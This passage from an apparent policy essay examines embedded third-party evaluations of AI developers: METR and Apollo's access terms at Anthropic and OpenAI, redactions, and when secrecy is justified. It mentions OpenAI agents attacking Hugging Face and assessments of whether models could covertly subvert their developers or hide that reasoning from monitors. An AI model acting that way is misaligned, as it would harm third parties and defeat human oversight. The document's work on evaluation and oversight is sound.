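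Silent exit is the most worrying of these terms, because METR at least exercised its own judgement over the other omissions. METR offered it to get companies to take part in a first attempt, which was probably reasonable. In later rounds, METR could publish the list of participants at the start, so a withdrawal would be visible even if the reason stayed private.

### Access and evidence

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) appeared on 24 September, shortly after the leading companies had promised to give evaluators access. It asks how to make the results of this access useful. Its title rightly distinguishes access from evidence. Access lets an evaluator look at a company's records, but the public gets evidence only if the evaluator finds the relevant records, interprets them correctly and can explain what they show.

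Evaluators can fail to find what matters because they have too little time or too narrow a task. Three outside researchers investigated OpenAI after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they had six days on site and so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they acknowledged had significantly worse judgement than human researchers. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) gives New York City's 2021 law on audits of AI hiring tools as an example of too narrow a task. The law seems to have covered too little to change employers' behaviour much.

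Non-public evidence is also difficult to interpret. METR writes in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were unsure about it too. In informal polls, users of the company's best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Infobae reports that METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, because people had put little effort into them and because one person's speed isn't the same as the company's. A less experienced evaluator with the same access might have presented the figure as a main finding.

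The reply to Brookings' distinction is that outsiders can't test some claims without access. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final version of a model couldn't have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Some of the worst dangers may come from models a company uses internally before release. Many dangers also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of the model.

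Apollo had a stake in this conclusion, since it was already preparing to become an embedded evaluator. Its argument is still right, because no test of a released model can show what an unreleased one did during training.

The measurements of Anthropic's pace illustrate both points. According to Infobae, the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 put the acceleration at 1.7 times. METR got a higher figure, 1.9, because it included data on models that Anthropic hadn't released. Nobody without that data could have made the calculation. But METR's 95% interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8, so the extra data didn't show that the earlier figure was wrong.

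Access also let METR disagree with Anthropic more precisely. METR read a private version of Anthropic's August report for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

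Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers make specific safety claims and that evaluators use their access to try to verify or falsify each one, then report the results publicly. This would have helped with Brookings' question, because readers could see which claims the evaluator had tested and which it had only discussed with staff. Apollo warns that embedding may still achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions.

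### What came of the September pledges

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding outside evaluators. He said the evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", according to Reuters. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised evaluators "employee-like access", but the two companies have since delivered quite different things.

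Anthropic has come closer to its promise, at least with METR. Reuters reports that the six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They still can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Not having access to the architecture could matter for some claims, such as whether a model can do much reasoning without writing it down.

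Anthropic plans three tiers of access for its evaluators, and only METR is in the top tier so far. Evaluators in the lowest tier do only narrow investigations. Those in the middle tier will get more information and have publication rights similar to METR's. SecureBio, in the lowest tier, is reviewing the August Risk Report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access after that review.

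On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo, Transluce (a nonprofit research laboratory) and Goodfire (a company that studies the internal workings of models). According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI will let them use some of the resources its own researchers use, including source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each assessment needs.

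| Assessor at OpenAI | What it will examine | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Misaligned behaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | The first phase covers only that run |
| Apollo | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether OpenAI would notice | OpenAI approves which staff it may speak to |
| Transluce | Gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests | OpenAI approves the models, documents and researchers |
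| Goodfire | Model internals during training | The findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

In his blog post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but says these terms don't meet Altman's pledge. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, agrees. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program* (2026), she points out that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages and only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees. Mother Jones, whose parent company has sued OpenAI, adds that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property.

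OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no agreed standards yet, that the company expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. These are fair points about a pilot, but assessors still don't have employee-like access. The restriction on conversations is particularly serious, because employees can tell an evaluator about problems it wouldn't have known to look for.

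Apollo's publication terms, which Mowshowitz quotes, are better than its access. OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless it can establish the fact independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions, so readers at least know where to be suspicious.

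Apollo also calls OpenAI's confirmation an "attestation", but the attestations STREAM describes come from independent parties. OpenAI is the company under assessment, so its confirmation can show that it stands behind a claim but not that anyone independent has checked it.

Apollo's assessment follows its own advice by testing four specific claims, including that training didn't encourage models to subvert their developers and that reasoning behind any subversion would be detectable. Apollo plans to publish two reports from the four-month assessment, including a list of questions it couldn't answer. By late November, the pledges had therefore produced mostly agreements. METR's assessment of Anthropic's pace appeared that month, but it didn't result from the pledge, since the work had begun well before and was separate from the embedded programme.

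### When secrecy is worth the cost

Companies withhold evidence to keep dangerous knowledge from attackers, to keep test questions out of training data and to protect trade secrets. Anthropic says it shares some evidence only with evaluators because the evidence could be used maliciously or is commercially sensitive.

The best reason to withhold information is that it is dangerous, because strangers would bear the harm if it were published. But this justifies withholding less than a developer might like. A working attack or laboratory protocol may need to stay secret, but the number of attempts, the score and the human baseline rarely do. The virology developer, for example, could withhold every prompt and still publish both the 38% and 61% figures.

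Keeping test questions secret protects later measurements, but it also hides faults like the ones outsiders found in SWE-bench Pro. A developer can make such faults easier to find by letting an independent specialist check the answer key and by publishing harmless questions after retiring the test.

Trade secrets are harder to judge, because the company both benefits from the secrecy and decides what counts as a secret. This hardly mattered in METR's review of the Opus 4.6 report, but it mattered a great deal in METR's assessment of Anthropic's pace, because the evidence about why research was speeding up was itself the trade secret. Anthropic told METR that the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could accelerate other developers.

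Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended this decision in a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could give others a roadmap for going faster, which would make the risks worse.

Both reasons are plausible, but outsiders can't tell how much each contributed. Showing the same evidence to a government institute would help distinguish them. An institute isn't a competitor, so a company that refused would need some other reason, such as the risk of a leak.

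That risk is real. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public AI models in March, and that attackers probed its systems in May but failed to reach internal data. METR believes they got no sensitive information in either case, but it treated both as near-misses. These incidents are a good reason to have evaluators work on the company's own hardware, as METR does at Anthropic. They are a much weaker reason to restrict what evaluators publish, because a company can check a short report for secrets more easily than an evaluator can defend a whole network.

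Secrecy also makes it harder for the field to learn. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that nobody can develop safety standards while relying on opaque judgement. She writes that the science of loss-of-control risk is very young and has no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control. A financial auditor can keep a client's books private because accounting has established rules, so other accountants know roughly how the auditor checked them. AI evaluation has no comparable rules, so other researchers need to see the evidence to judge the method. Cotra works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, and the transparency she argues for would make the public less dependent on METR's word.

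A redaction can also be evidence about what the missing passage says. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that a passage is alarming, and that developers redact alarming passages twice as often as harmless ones. Seeing it redacted should raise her estimate to about 18%. A credible attestation that the passage doesn't affect the conclusion could lower that estimate, but the developer's own assurance would lower it much less, because a developer with something to hide would say the same thing.

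To help readers understand the redactions in its November assessment, METR summarized them at the top and included a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. It acknowledged that it had trouble describing some of the redactions without revealing what they concealed.

Anthropic could go further by giving such redactions an expiry date. Details of how it trained models in October 2026 may be of little use to a competitor two years later, but researchers could still use them to check whether METR judged the evidence correctly. SB 53 already requires large developers to keep the unredacted versions of their published documents for five years, so releasing them later would take little extra work.
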